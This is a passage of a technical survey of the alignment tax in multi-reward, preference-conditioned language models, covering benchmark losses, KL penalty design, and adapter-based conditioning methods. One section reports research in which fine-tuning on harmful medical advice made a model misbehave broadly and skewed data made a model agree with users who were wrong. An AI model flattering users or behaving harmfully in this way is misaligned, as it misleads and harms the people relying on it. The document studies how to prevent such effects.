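Some of these measured losses may only reflect changes in how the model writes its answers. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings and tested it on three narrow tasks with exact output formats. One task was to extract a company's ticker, a section number and a date. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6% when scored by exact match and 98.8% when "1" was also accepted for "Item 1".

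However, some apparent collapses are real. By the end of training, scores had fallen by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on writing structured tool calls and 30.16 on a routing task, from 93.75% to 63.59%. The routing task requires the model to assign a query to one of five categories and output only the label. The model gave an invalid label 10.6% of the time and a valid but wrong one 25.8%, so counting every invalid label as correct would raise accuracy only to 74.2%.

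This happened even though Yuan's objective includes a term that keeps the preferred responses likely, and even though he trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters. That term resembles replay, but it replays only the alignment data, which contained no routing examples. Most of his preference pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones, and a bare label is very different from that style. Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the preferred style, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

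He also trained with eight random seeds, changing nothing else, and final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. The tasks are specialised and the model is small, so these figures don't carry over to MMLU or GSM8K, but they make single-run results harder to trust.

### Reasoning models and online reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so alignment has more to disrupt. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports the worst case, in which fine-tuning on a dataset of direct refusals lowered one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points and another model's by 14.64. Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a different safety dataset, reduced reasoning accuracy less but also improved safety less.

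Online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on responses it writes during training, did less harm in tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *SAVeR²*. They trained three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with PPO or GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, using safety as the only reward. They compared the resulting models with ones trained by STAR-1, which teaches models to imitate safe reasoning, by Alpha-Align, another reinforcement-learning method, and by their own method, SAVeR². The scores are averages over two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU.

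| Parameters | Before | PPO | GRPO | STAR-1 | Alpha-Align | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 44.09 | 44.21 | 43.45 | 43.98 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 62.10 | 61.75 | 61.46 | 59.95 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 72.21 | 72.49 | 68.70 | 64.36 | 73.84 |

PPO and GRPO lowered the five-test average by 0.9 to 3.8 points, while still making a large difference to safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.03 to 83.50 with PPO and to 78.65 with GRPO. But reinforcement learning doesn't always keep the loss in general ability this small. Alpha-Align, which also uses reinforcement learning, lowered the largest model's average by 9 points, more than the imitation method did. PPO and GRPO were baselines for a competing method, and careful tuning might have improved their results. One of the mathematics tests, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems,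 so one more wrong answer there lowers the five-test average by 0.7 points.

SAVeR² comes close to eliminating the average loss, partly through a modern form of replay. Sun and colleagues mix mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems into the safety training and reward correct answers to them. They also adjust the safety update. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace g_s with

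g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) · g_r

which removes the part of the safety update that points against reasoning. For a small enough step, the safety update then does no harm to the reasoning problems in the current batch. It promises nothing about abilities that those problems don't exercise.

Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.80 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 39.76 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It scored 93.06 and 33.73 after training with the full method, and 90.60 and 30.13 when the reasoning problems were left out. The full method therefore preserved the mathematics score but left coding six points lower, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Because the full method rewards mathematics and code directly, a conditioned model trained on safety alone would compare poorly with a specialist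 trained this way.

### The usual range, and what falls first

DPO changed the average benchmark score of instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters by between about +1 and −5.5 points. Online reinforcement learning on a plain safety reward lowered scores by roughly 1 to 4 points, and refusal training lowered those of reasoning models by about 15. A conditioned model that scores three points below its reference model has therefore lost no more than many models trained on a single objective.

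Exact instruction-following and multi-step mathematics usually decline first, while code is less consistent and multiple-choice knowledge tends to hold up. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example, using an adapter whose strength controls how strongly the model is aligned. Raising that strength from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82.22 to 65.50 on GSM8K, but only from 71.39 to 69.31 on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.3 points on GSM8K and none on MMLU.

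This ordering may reflect the tests as much as the abilities. Kim and colleagues scored MMLU and ARC-Challenge by checking which option the model found most probable, without having it write anything. On GSM8K the model has to write a whole solution, and small errors compound. If the reliability of each step falls from 99% to 98%, the accuracy of a ten-step solution falls from 90% to 82%, while accuracy on a single-step question falls by only one point. Sun and colleagues instead had a language model judge the answers to knowledge questions, and found that GRPO lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.7 points on MMLU and 1.0 on MATH-500. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model can still reason and write as well as it did before alignment.

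## Setting the KL penalty when one model serves many weightings

In the usual training objective, only the KL penalty keeps a model near its reference, so its coefficient β is the obvious setting to adjust when alignment reduces general ability too much. A given β leads to one amount of drift in a specialist model, but to a different amount at each weighting in a preference-conditioned model.

### The optimum for each weighting

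For one prompt x and one weighting w, training maximises E[ w · r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ). The best possible distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its weighted reward:

π\*(y|x, w) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( w · r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x, w)

Z(x, w) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

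w · r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y|x, w) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x, w)

Putting this into the objective gives

E[ w · r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x, w) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

Only the last term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective peaks when π equals π\*. *Retaining by Doing* uses the same identity for a single reward.

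A specialist has one such target, while a conditioned model has one for every weighting and is trained to minimise its average divergence from all of them.

The formula depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio w · r / β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β copied from another paper therefore means little unless the rewards have the same scale.

The three-answer example from the first section shows how drift varies. The full answer gets rewards of (1, 0), the refusal (0, 1) and the careful answer (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third and β is 0.25.

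| Weighting (helpful, harmless) | Full answer | Refusal | Careful answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 72% | 1% | 27% | 0.45 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 47% | 6% | 47% | 0.21 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 21% | 21% | 58% | 0.12 |

The weighting (0, 1) mirrors (1, 0), so its divergence is also 0.45. The optimal model drifts almost four times as far at the extremes as in the middle, because the weighted scores are more spread out there. They run from 0 to 1 at (1, 0) but only from 0.5 to 0.75 at (0.5, 0.5), where the two rewards partly cancel. When the drift is small, the relationship is approximately

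KL( π\* ‖ π_ref ) ≈ Var( w · r ) / 2β²

where the variance is over responses that the reference model writes. Two rewards that agreed would not cancel, and the drift would then vary less. If one reward had a much wider scale than the other, the model would drift furthest at the weightings that favour it.

An average over weightings can hide this. If a developer draws (0.5, 0.5) for 80% of training prompts and each extreme weighting for 10%, the average divergence is 0.19 nats. A training log that records only the average would not show that users at either extreme get a model with a divergence of 0.45 nats.

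Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, and other training choices also affect the drift. Karouzos and Aletras start training at (0.5, 0.5) and gradually widen the range, so the extremes get less training, which may offset some of their stronger pull. They also standardise each reward before weighting it. If the standardised rewards have correlation ρ, their weighted sum has variance 1 at (1, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2 at (0.5, 0.5), so conflicting rewards still pull harder at the extremes. They then standardise the weighted sums across the batch, which would even out the pull if every response in the batch had the same weighting, but less so if the batch had mixed weightings. Because so many choices affect the drift, the only safe way to know it at a given weighting is to measure it there.

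### Making the strength of the penalty an input

Conditioned Language Policy (CLP), the method of Wang and colleagues, lets the user set the strength of the penalty as well as the reward weighting. It writes the objective as

(1 − α) · E[ w · r(x, y) ] − α · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Dividing this objective by 1 − α gives the usual one with β = α / (1 − α). An α of 0.2 corresponds to the β of 0.25 in the example, and an α of 0.01 to a β of about 0.01. At α = 1 the reward term disappears, and the model maximizes the objective by matching its reference.

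At each training step, CLP draws α along with w and builds the model for that pair by averaging parameters:

θ(α, w) = (1 − m(α)) · ( w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ ) + m(α) · θ_ref

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the trained parameters for the two rewards, and m is a fixed function that converts α into the reference model's share. This resembles averaging a model with its reference after alignment, a remedy for the alignment tax described in the previous section, but CLP trains the parameters under the averaging that users will later apply.

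Wang and colleagues tested this input with a single fixed reward, training a 220-million-parameter T5 model to summarise news articles. The reward was 90% a learned score for whether the summary follows from the article and 10% word overlap with a human summary, which they added to discourage exploitation of the learned score. Varying α from 1 to 0.01 moved the model smoothly from the reference to the most heavily fine-tuned version, and reward and KL divergence rose together. However, a version that mixed only the final layer did not trade reward against KL evenly.

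They compared CLP with decoding-time realignment, which adjusts the strength of alignment without any further training. It runs a weakly penalised model alongside the reference model and blends their predictions for each token. The closed-form optimum explains why blending works. If π\* is optimal for β, then

π_ref^(1−s) · (π\*)^s ∝ π_ref · exp( s · w · r / β )

which is the optimum for a penalty of β / s. Setting s to 0.5 therefore doubles the penalty. The result is exact for probabilities of whole responses and approximate for token-by-token blending, because each step normalises its probabilities separately. CLP's curve of reward against KL was competitive with realignment's. It also generated text about twice as fast, since realignment has to run two models for every token.

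The experiment shows that one model can cover a range of penalty strengths, but it measured only reward and KL, so we don't know how much general ability a user would recover by raising α. When m(1) = 1 and the averaging includes every parameter, α = 1 restores the reference model exactly, including its general ability. If the averaging includes only some parameters, the rest stay as training left them, and part of any loss in ability could remain.

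With this input, the developer of a model with several rewards could measure the drift at each weighting after training and raise α wherever the drift is too large. Wang and colleagues held α fixed in their main experiments with two and three rewards, at 0.01 in the two-reward case, so those results don't show how well the two inputs work together.

### Whether drift on the training prompts predicts forgetting

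Limiting KL divergence helps preserve general ability only if divergence tracks the loss of that ability. The main evidence that it does comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, and the strongest part is their small image experiment.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many output distributions could score perfectly. Across about 500 saved models per training method, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original networks on the digit images predicted the decline on clothing better than any other measure they tried.

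| Change measured between the original and the fine-tuned network | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in parameters (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

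They also ran an intervention, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They calculated the perfectly accurate labelling closest in KL to the original network and trained on it with supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

The evidence that divergence itself drives forgetting is weaker for language models, where the R² is lower, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They also acknowledge that they cannot explain why drift on a new task would disrupt old knowledge.

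Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty in any of their reinforcement-learning runs on language models, so they didn't test whether one helps. They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the reference model without one, because it learns from responses that the model already writes. Their supporting theorem assumes that every response is either right or wrong, and shows that training then converges to the always-right distribution nearest to the reference. A helpfulness score has no cutoff between right and wrong, so without a penalty the model can always gain by shifting more probability to its highest-scoring response. The tendency to stay close to the reference may therefore be weaker for the models considered here.

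Later studies found weaker or inconsistent correlations, and *Retaining by Doing*, which found a correlation of 0.52, includes some large reversals. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to MMLU questions had a divergence of 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. The same model trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Response length may explain some of this, since divergence adds up over tokens.

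In these studies, the link between divergence and forgetting comes mostly from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning led to less divergence and less forgetting, but when it compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with more divergence did not always forget more. A conditioned model and a properly matched specialist are trained with the same algorithm, so it isn't clear that the difference in their divergence would predict the difference in their general ability.

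### Whether the penalty itself reduces forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* also compared reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The researchers trained each model on instruction-following, MMLU questions or Countdown, and tested it on the tasks it had not trained on. Removing the penalty made little difference to the balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction-following.

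That exception matters because most runs had almost no forgetting to prevent. With the penalty, the larger Llama and Qwen models lost at most 0.2 points on average in five of six settings, and 3.4 points in the sixth, where Llama was trained on instruction-following. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a penalty does when training causes substantial forgetting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. For the four-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty lowered the average score on eleven benchmarks outside the training tasks from 59.50 to 53.09. They conclude that a KL penalty on the current task's prompts makes learning worse without consistently improving retention.

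Luo and colleagues' figures for that model favor the penalty more than their conclusion suggests. With the penalty, average accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 58.67% just after training on each task to 52.15% at the end of the sequence, compared with a fall of 10.9 points without it, from 59.34% to 48.46%. The penalty lowered accuracy just after training by 0.7 points and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points, although they did not see a consistent gain across the three model sizes they tried.

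A stronger penalty can also limit what a model learns about a new task without restoring its scores on general benchmarks. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports this for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, using benchmarks such as GPQA and GSM8K and penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged. The model learned from fixed answers rather than its own, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

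### Penalising drift on other prompts

One likely reason for these weak results is that the usual KL penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. If those prompts ask for advice or tempt the model to be harmful, the penalty limits changes in how the model answers them. It limits changes on GSM8K problems only to the extent that the model's behaviour generalises from one kind of prompt to the other.

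Luo and colleagues give a bound that makes the point precisely. For a task whose scores lie between 0 and 1,

| change in average score | ≤ √( D / 2 )

where D is the KL divergence over whole responses to that task's own prompts. Even a divergence of 0.12 nats would allow a loss of up to 25 percentage points, and at 2 nats the bound rules out nothing. Actual losses can be far smaller. But a low divergence on the training prompts gives no guarantee at all for a benchmark unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

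The alternative is to measure drift on separate prompts that represent the abilities worth keeping. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a setting close to ordinary alignment. The researchers first trained Qwen3 models on mathematics. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' chat, as scored by a reward model, while penalising drift on prompts drawn separately from the chat data.

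They compared two directions of KL divergence. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over responses from the model in training. Forward KL averages over responses from the reference model:

KL( π_ref ‖ π ) = constant − E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref

Minimising this KL penalty amounts to training the model to keep the reference model's answers likely. This is a form of replay that doesn't need the original pretraining text. CoKL compares the two models only on correct responses, so it doesn't tie the new model to the reference model's mistakes or overall error rate.

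The table gives the share of the maths score retained, then the share of the chat improvement achieved. On this scale, the model before chat training is at 100 for maths and 0 for chat, and the model trained without a KL penalty is at 0 for maths and 100 for chat.

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68 / 85 | 71 / 93 | 72 / 101 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 / 102 | 73 / 98 | 75 / 101 |
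| Qwen3-4B | −340 / 78 | 45 / 102 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL prevented 71% and 73% of the loss in maths performance in the two smaller models and 45% in the largest, and it reduced the chat improvement by at most 7%. Reverse KL was much less reliable. Its score of −340 for the largest model means that the model did worse at maths with the penalty than without it, although this scale exaggerates changes when the loss without a penalty is small. The retention tests covered only maths, which the models had just been trained on, so they don't show whether the models retained knowledge or coding ability.

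*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using a small set of extra data to add a capability to a model without losing alignment. A developer of a steerable model has the reverse problem, adding alignment without losing capability, but in both cases the model must learn one thing without changing another.

In their first setting, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses.

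The second setting used a small Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, users who proposed an answer were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The extra data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on that data again looked promising, but a method that removes the part of each update aligned with the gradient on the extra data did better. The confidence intervals were wide even with six training seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

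A reader of the post was surprised that the penalty beat mixing by so much, since penalising drift on a model's own answers should be similar to training on more of them. The forward KL formula above supports that intuition. It suggests that where the answers come from may matter more than whether they are used in a penalty or as extra data, because answers written by someone else pull the model toward a new style.

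Azarbal and colleagues found that narrow data mainly protected behaviour on related topics. In the second setting, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems. If general capability behaves the same way, a KL penalty on mathematics prompts may do little to protect coding ability, and a developer would need prompts from each area worth protecting.

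### Choosing a penalty and what it costs in reward

The table gives the KL divergence, then the expected weighted reward, for different KL penalty settings in the three-answer example. The reference model's expected reward is 0.58 at every weighting.

| Setting | At (1, 0) | At (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β of 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.12 / 0.64 |
| Fixed β of 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.78 | 0.01 / 0.60 |
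| KL target of 0.12 at every weighting | 0.12 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.64 |
| KL target of 0.45 at every weighting | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.70 |

The simplest choice is to use the same β for every weighting. This gives the highest average reward for its average divergence, because at the optimum a small increase in divergence raises the reward by β times that amount at every weighting, so shifting divergence between weightings doesn't help. The drawback is that a β high enough to limit divergence at the extreme weightings also reduces the reward gain at the middle ones. Raising β to 0.73 lowers the divergence at (1, 0) to 0.12, but it also removes two thirds of the reward gain at (0.5, 0.5), where divergence was already small.

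A KL target for each weighting avoids that loss. The developer measures the divergence at several weightings during training, raising β where the divergence is above the target and lowering it where the divergence is below. In the example, a target of 0.12 reduces reward only at the extreme weightings, where the gain over the reference model shrinks from 0.34 to 0.20. Targets suit a developer who cares about the worst-served users, or who expects ability to fall sharply once the divergence passes some level. The targets have to be upper limits, because holding every weighting at exactly 0.45 would loosen the penalty in the middle and nearly quadruple the divergence there, while adding 0.06 to the reward.

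Neither setting deals with the problem that the divergence comes from the training prompts. A penalty on general prompts addresses it directly, by adding a term to the objective for each weighting:

γ · E[ log π(y′|x′, w) ]

Here x′ is a general prompt, y′ is the reference model's response to it, and γ sets the strength of the term. The weighting w has to vary in this term too, because a model trained with the term only at (0.5, 0.5) could still lose general ability at (1, 0).

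The chat experiments suggest that such a term can be added with little loss of reward, because the general prompts and the reward prompts involve different tasks. However, when the researchers tried γ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 with CoKL, an excessive γ limited the chat improvement. The term also teaches a conditioned model to answer general prompts the same way at every weighting, which is desirable for arithmetic or programming. If the general prompts also include requests for advice, where users want the weighting to matter, the term will make the model less steerable.

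It makes sense to start with a fixed β, record the divergence at each weighting, and add a divergence target for each weighting if the model drifts much further at the extremes than elsewhere. If general ability still falls, a forward KL penalty on general prompts is better supported than a larger β, although the evidence comes from models trained on a single reward. The specialists need the same treatment, as with the other remedies for the alignment tax.

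## Choosing where the weighting enters the model: prompt, adapters or full parameters

A KL penalty limits how far a conditioned model's outputs drift from the reference model's. How the weighting enters the model determines which parameters can cause that drift, how many of them the developer must store, and whether the reference model is still available after training. The weighting can be text in the prompt, or it can control how the model combines trained parameters, which may be full copies of its layers or small adapters.

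### A weighting written in the prompt

Writing the weighting in the prompt leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Wang and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their summarising models. They began each prompt with the names of the two rewards, each followed by its weight repeated several times, so a weight of 0.4 on factuality became "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". Repeating the number helped the model attend to it, but further repetitions did not always help more.

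Stating the weighting in the prompt adds no parameters, but it takes up part of the context window, and the results depend on its wording. The developer must separately decide which parameters to train. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself, whereas Karouzos and Aletras froze the model, trained one adapter and stated the reward weights in a sentence after the prompt.

Changing the model's own parameters and adding an adapter differ when a user gives no weighting. If fine-tuning has changed the model's own parameters, an ordinary prompt runs through the changed network. Training covered only prompts with a weighting, so the objective doesn't specify whether the model should return to its old behaviour without one, act as it does at some middle weighting or do something else. A loaded adapter causes the same problem, but the developer can remove the adapter.

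In an earlier method, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) trained a model in two stages to produce good or bad responses according to a control token, a marker that accompanies the prompt. As *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* describes, they first froze the model and trained only the control tokens, which could be a series of learned input vectors or a set of LoRA weights. Removing the tokens after this stage would have restored the original model. They then fine-tuned the whole model together with the tokens, because they expected a frozen model to limit performance. After this second stage, removing the tokens would no longer restore the original model.

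Xue and colleagues added the frozen stage because they suspected that a single token is too small to train well alongside a whole language model. A weighting in the prompt may have a similar problem, since a few digits have to change the model's behaviour throughout a long response. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let users choose how much a model should guard against its worst outputs. Feeding that choice directly into selected parameters controlled the model more reliably than writing it in the prompt. The result is only suggestive for reward weightings, since users were choosing a level of caution instead.

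### A copy of the parameters for each reward

CLP, the main method of Wang and colleagues, stores a separate copy of selected parameters for each reward and averages the copies in proportion to the reward weights. Each copy starts with the reference model's values.

Each copy's gradient is the gradient for the averaged parameters multiplied by that reward's weight. At (0.9, 0.1) the helpfulness copy receives nine times the gradient of the harmlessness copy, and at (1, 0) the harmlessness copy receives none. But both copies learn from the combined score, so the helpfulness copy, unlike a helpfulness specialist in a rewarded soup, also learns about harmlessness whenever both weights are above zero.

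With m rewards, a set S of copied parameters and a remainder R, the model stores

m · |S| + |R|

parameters. Copying everything doubles the model for two rewards. For T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, that means 1.54 billion. Wang and colleagues also tried copying only the attention parameters. In T5-large they copied the first 12 of 24 attention layers, about 20% of the model, which brings the total for two rewards to about 924 million. Their smallest version copies only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token, and it responded less well to the weighting.

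CLP also trains the parameters it does not copy, so copying fewer saves memory but does not protect more of the model. These shared parameters receive the full gradient at every step, whatever the weighting. In the attention version of T5-large, they make up about 80% of the model, and any damage to them affects every user.

### The weighting inside one low-rank adapter

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

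W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Developers usually add a separate adapter to each of many matrices in the network.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weighting inside such an adapter. They write the added matrix as a sum of directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

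W(w) = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ + s · Σₜ wₜ pₜqₜᵀ

The first sum has eight directions. Training sets their strengths σⱼ, and the user can't change them. The second sum has one direction for each reward, with the user's weight wₜ as its strength. Training also adjusts the directions in both sums and the factor s, which is different for each matrix. Zhong and colleagues needed s because the learned strengths were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, while a weight can be as large as 1. Replacing s with a constant made the results much worse.

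With two rewards, moving the weighting from (1, 0) to (0, 1) therefore changes each matrix along only two directions, while the eight shared directions stay active at every weighting. If the shared directions caused most of the damage to general ability, I would expect a fairly even loss across weightings. This is a guess from the formula, and it could be wrong because changing two directions in each of many layers can still produce very different models.

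Adding another reward requires few extra parameters. Zhong and colleagues put a rank-8 adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model at nearly 20 million parameters, or about 2.5 million per direction. Two rewards, which use ten directions, would therefore need about 25 million parameters, and ten rewards, which use eighteen, about 45 million. Ten separate rank-8 adapters would need about 200 million.

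They also found that adapting only the first ten layers, or only the attention or feed-forward layers, worked about as well as adapting all of them, but adapting only the last ten did not. The final-layer version of CLP was also weak, so a weighting that enters late seems to have less influence, perhaps because earlier layers have already determined much of what the model will write.

### One adapter for each reward

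Karouzos and Aletras call their method LambdaMix. It freezes the model and gives each reward its own adapter:

W(w) = W₀ + (α/r) · Σₜ wₜBₜAₜ

Here r is the rank of each adapter, and α is a fixed scaling constant (not the KL setting that CLP calls α). They set r to 8 and α to 128, so each adapter's product is multiplied by 16 before the weighting applies. Every Bₜ starts at zero, so before training the model equals the reference at every weighting.

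The combined score updates every adapter whose weight is above zero, so each adapter learns from all the rewards, as in CLP.

Separate adapters come to behave differently because each mixture is trained toward its own reward weighting. Having separate adapters is not enough to give the user control. In one test, Karouzos and Aletras varied the mixture during training but always scored the responses at (0.5, 0.5). The average helpfulness of the resulting Qwen3.5-9B model varied by only 0.12 across mixtures, compared with 1.93 when the reward weights varied with the mixture.

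In the formula, the parameter change at (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the changes at the two extremes, so it can't be bigger than the larger of the two. If the two adapters' changes are equal in size and orthogonal, the change in the middle is about 71% as large as at either end, even though its rank is higher, up to 16 instead of 8. This fits with the smaller drift at middle weightings in the three-answer example, though a smaller parameter change doesn't always change a network's outputs less.

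### Routing among adapter experts

*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining design, HoE, which starts with one already trained model per reward. HoE subtracts the reference parameters from each model's parameters and compresses the difference into a LoRA adapter, called an expert. To serve intermediate weightings, it merges the models' parameter changes into additional experts, using methods that strengthen useful changes and suppress conflicting ones.

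HoE then freezes the experts and trains routers, small linear layers that use the network's internal state to set how much each expert contributes. Each router corresponds to one weighting. When a user requests a weighting between those with routers, HoE blends the outputs of the routers for the nearest weightings.

In CLP, Panacea and LambdaMix, the weighting alone determines the parameters, so at (0.5, 0.5) a recipe and an algebra problem go through the same network. An HoE router can give the two prompts different mixtures of experts. It could learn to use the less disruptive expert for algebra, but the training objective doesn't encourage this unless algebra affects one of the rewards. Li and colleagues also include no KL term in their stated router objective, although they include one in the specialists' objective.

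HoE is described as requiring no model training, which is true only if suitable specialists already exist and the routers aren't counted. Karouzos and Aletras built their own version from two specialists and one merged expert, and count three training stages. They also compare how many adapter parameters each method stores for Qwen3.5-9B with two rewards.

| Method | Training runs | Stored adapter parameters | Weightings available |
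|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting in the prompt, one adapter | 1 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Merging two specialists | 2 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE | 3 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Separate specialists | 5 | 33.1 million | Five |

Panacea uses ten directions, compared with eight in a single adapter, so it would need about 8.3 million parameters on the same matrices. All these figures are very small compared with the model's nine billion parameters. Copying every parameter for a second reward, as the largest version of CLP does, would add another nine billion, about 680 times as many as LambdaMix stores in total.

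### Recovering the reference model

If the base is frozen, the developer can undo the fine-tuning exactly by removing the adapters, which leaves W₀ in every layer. With the other designs, the developer has to keep a separate copy of the reference model.

| Design | What training changes | How to recover the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting in the prompt, full fine-tuning | The model's own parameters | Load a saved copy |
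| Weighting in the prompt, one adapter | The adapter | Remove it |
| CLP, all parameters copied | Every copy | Load a saved copy |
| CLP, attention or final layer copied | The copies and the shared remainder | Load a saved copy |
| Panacea | The directions and their strengths | Remove the whole adapter |
| LambdaMix | One adapter per reward | Remove them, or set all weights to zero |
| HoE | The routers, after specialist training | Remove the experts |

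The user's weighting can't reliably restore the reference model. Weights that sum to 1 always leave at least one LambdaMix adapter active, so the mixed model would match the reference only if the adapters happened to cancel out. Setting both weights to zero restores W₀, but (0, 0) is not a valid weighting. In Panacea, even zero weights would not restore W₀, because the eight shared directions would remain. CLP's separate KL setting restores only the parameters that CLP copied.

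A developer can merge LambdaMix's adapters into W₀ to speed up generation at one fixed weighting. Keeping an untouched copy of W₀ is then worthwhile, because subtracting the adapters later may leave small rounding errors.

Recovering the reference model by switching the adapters off is useful when requests fall into separate groups. A company could switch them off for a batch of mathematics problems and on for open conversation. This is less useful for one conversation that needs both, and the reference model lacks whatever the alignment training added. Being able to recover it also doesn't show how much general ability the model has at (0.5, 0.5), where the adapters are on. The alignment tax and the conditioning cost both concern the model with the adapters on.

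A frozen base makes it easy to weaken the fine-tuning. Multiplying every adapter's contribution by 0.5 averages the adapted and reference parameters without needing a second copy of the model. This averaging is the remedy from Lin and colleagues' work on the alignment tax. But the developer would have to test the result, because LambdaMix never trains with the adapters at half strength.

### Whether small adapters protect general ability

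On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix trains about 0.15% as many parameters as the model contains. Even an addition this small could still do a lot of harm to the model's general ability.

The usual evidence for this view is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which Biderman and colleagues published in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, either with LoRA or by updating all the parameters. The training data ranged from about 100,000 instruction examples to billions of tokens of raw text. LoRA preserved more of the model's performance in other areas, but at the usual low ranks the model learned substantially less of the new subject.

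The two results are hard to separate because a model that has barely begun to learn programming has also had little opportunity to forget, and stopping full fine-tuning early might preserve as much of what the model could already do. Crediting the adapter requires comparing the two methods at points where they have learned equally well, as recommended in the second section for specialists and conditioned models. The study is also a poor match for most conditioned models, since it used supervised training on text that the model hadn't written.

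Later work weakened the idea that adapters necessarily learn less. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the company Thinking Machines in 2025, found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on instruction datasets of ordinary size, given a suitable learning rate and adapters throughout the network. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapters' capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a reward carries very little information per response, so a small adapter can store it.

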